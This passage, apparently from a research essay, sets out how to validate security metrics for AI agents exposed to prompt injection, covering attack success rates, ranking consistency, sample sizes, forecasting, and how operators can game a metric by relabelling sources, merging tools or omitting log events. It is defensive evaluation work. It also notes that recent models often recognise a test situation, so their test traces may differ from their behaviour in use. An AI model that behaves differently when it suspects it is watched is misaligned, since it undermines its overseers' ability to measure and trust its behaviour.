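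A metric can also fall while attacks succeed as often as before. In an experiment by Iyer and Babu, a simulated agent obeyed every planted instruction it could carry out. Showing the agent only the ten tools whose descriptions best matched the request cut the average number of visible risky tools from 26 to 2.66, but attacks still succeeded 100% of the time because the one tool the attacker needed was still visible. A tester should therefore compare the effect of removing the tool the attack needs with the effect of removing a risky tool it doesn't use. If the metric falls equally in both cases, it is measuring how many tools are available rather than how likely this attack is to succeed.

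The attackers also have to be good enough to succeed sometimes. In a pilot for *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.2 read the planted instructions in all 20 attacked runs and never followed them. The older recorded traces in the same paper had an attack success rate of 45.7%. If no attacks succeed, a change of permissions can't reduce the success rate, so a tester with a resistant model has to either use stronger attackers or dictate the model's output to test the rest of the system.

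### Ranking agents as independent attackers would

An operator choosing between two agents wants to know whether the one with the lower score is harder to attack. To test this, researchers would score a varied set of agents and finalize the scores. Attackers who have not seen the scores would then try to compromise each agent, with the same number of attempts and the same definition of success for every agent.

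One source of attacks is a public competition described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025). Its organisers selected 4,700 successful attacks, which had elicited 44 kinds of forbidden behaviour, and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. They planned to keep the set private and renew it through later competitions, which would make it harder for developers to train against it.

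The attackers' rankings must be consistent. *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) re-adapted its attacks and found that the new ranking of models had a correlation of 0.57 with the original. If 0.57 is typical of two equally good sets of attacks, then even a perfect measure of security would have a correlation of only about √0.57, or 0.75, with either ranking.

Agreement can be far lower between tests with different content. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) compared fifteen detectors of injected instructions, and the one that ranked first on one benchmark ranked thirteenth on another. Part of the solution is to compare tests that measure the same thing. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), the rankings from two kinds of safety test were almost unrelated (Kendall's tau of −0.02), but tau rose to 0.67 when the comparison included only tests of whether a model refuses harmful requests. A validation study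 should therefore focus on one harm throughout.

Simple labelling mistakes can do as much damage. Hossain and Haldar at first counted refusals as successful attacks, until they found that the "security" field in AgentDojo's banking tasks is true when the attack succeeds. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) calculates AgentDojo's attack success rate as one minus security and reports a rate of 100% for Claude Opus 4.6. The model's rates elsewhere are much lower, and the same reversal might explain the discrepancy. Reading a few traces by hand before calculating any correlation would catch such a mistake.

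The number of agents matters more than most studies allow for. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of $r$ with the usual 5% significance test, a study needs about

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 + 0.84}{\operatorname{artanh}(r)}\right)^2 + 3$$

independent systems. That is about 29 for a correlation of 0.5 and 85 for a correlation of 0.3. Smaller samples can mislead badly. In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), two safety scores had a correlation of −0.64 across seven models, which looked like a trade-off. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

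Unreliable measurements raise these numbers because noise weakens the observed correlation. If the metric has a reliability of 0.69 and the attackers' results one of 0.57, a true correlation of 0.5 will appear as about 0.31, and the study needs about 77 systems instead of 29. Averaging the metric over five runs lowers the required number to about 58. The systems also have to be independent. Thirty configurations of one assistant with the same model do not count as thirty independent systems, and neither do Hossain and Haldar's 274 pairs, which came from two models.

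The metric should also predict better than a simpler measure, such as the number of tools an agent has. Counting tools takes a minute, and in the results of Luo and colleagues, the count ranks the three sets of permissions in the same order as the blast radius. A useful comparison needs agents on which the two measures disagree. They disagree in the same paper for two methods, one of which left 21.4 tools and a blast radius of 58.6%, while the other left fewer tools (19.0) but a larger radius (61.7%). Luo and colleagues did not report attack results for these two methods.

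A regression can test whether the metric helps predict attack success beyond what the number of tools and the agent's model already predict. The model has to be included because it explained most of the differences in attack success that Hossain and Haldar observed. If the metric adds nothing to these two variables, it isn't worth the effort of collecting traces.

### Forecasting later findings

A forecasting test scores agents before the outcomes occur. Researchers would choose a list of agents, record the exact version and score of each, and publish or seal the scores. After six or twelve months, they would count the new findings for every agent on the list, including those with none.

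A trace metric could be tested against disclosed vulnerabilities. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) assembles a dataset of them for software that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP). In its first version, 87.5% of the confirmed vulnerabilities rank as high or critical, so severity would hardly distinguish one agent from another. Many of these are ordinary software flaws, such as a server's failure to check a tool's arguments, so a metric that follows untrusted text through an agent's decisions may reveal little about them.

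Public counts also depend on how many people are looking, so a fairer outcome would be the number of problems auditors find when they spend the same number of hours on each agent. The study would still have to be large. Suppose auditors later find a serious problem in 15% of the agents with high scores and 5% of those with low scores. Researchers would need about 137 agents in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference.

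A metric that forecasts successfully in one half-year needs testing again in the next, especially if operators have replaced the models. *Towards Foundational Security Metrics* (Mansourzadeh and Somayaji, 2024) points out that a system can become insecure without changing, because attackers have learned something new. Recent models also often identify their situation as a possible test, so test traces may not represent how they behave in use.

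### Gaming the metric

Once customers or regulators look at a metric, operators have a reason to improve the number without improving the agent.

The easiest way to lower the metric without improving security is to relabel sources. If the operator of the office assistant labels all suppliers' emails as trusted, the influence fraction falls from 3/5 to 0/5, but a thief can still redirect the payment. An auditor can check the labels by sending a harmless message with a random code from an outside account. If the log marks the code as trusted, the label is wrong. The auditor should repeat this for every place where a stranger can write, including those operators tend to forget, such as the issue title in the Cline attack.

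An operator can also lower these metrics by merging privileged tools. If one call updates the tracker, sends the summary and pays the invoice, the office run has three privileged effects instead of five, and the influence fraction drops from 3/5 to 1/3. Putting all six of the assistant's risky tools behind one name would reduce a count of risky tools from six to one. Counting files changed, messages sent and payments completed, instead of calls, guards against this. It also stops an operator from diluting the harm fraction by splitting an edit into many calls, because the finished tracker counts as one changed file.

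Omitting events from the log is harder to detect, because the remaining trace can look normal. *Knowing what not to attack* (Abdollahi, 2026) recommends logs that nobody can edit after the fact and that the agent has no permission to write to. This protects the entries from the agent but doesn't guarantee that the operator's software records every event.

An auditor can test for gaps in a trace by picking effects at random from records outside the operator's control, such as bank statements and the mail provider's delivery records, and checking that each one appears in the trace. If the trace contains all 59 effects in a random sample, the auditor can be 95% confident that it omits no more than about 5% of effects of that kind.
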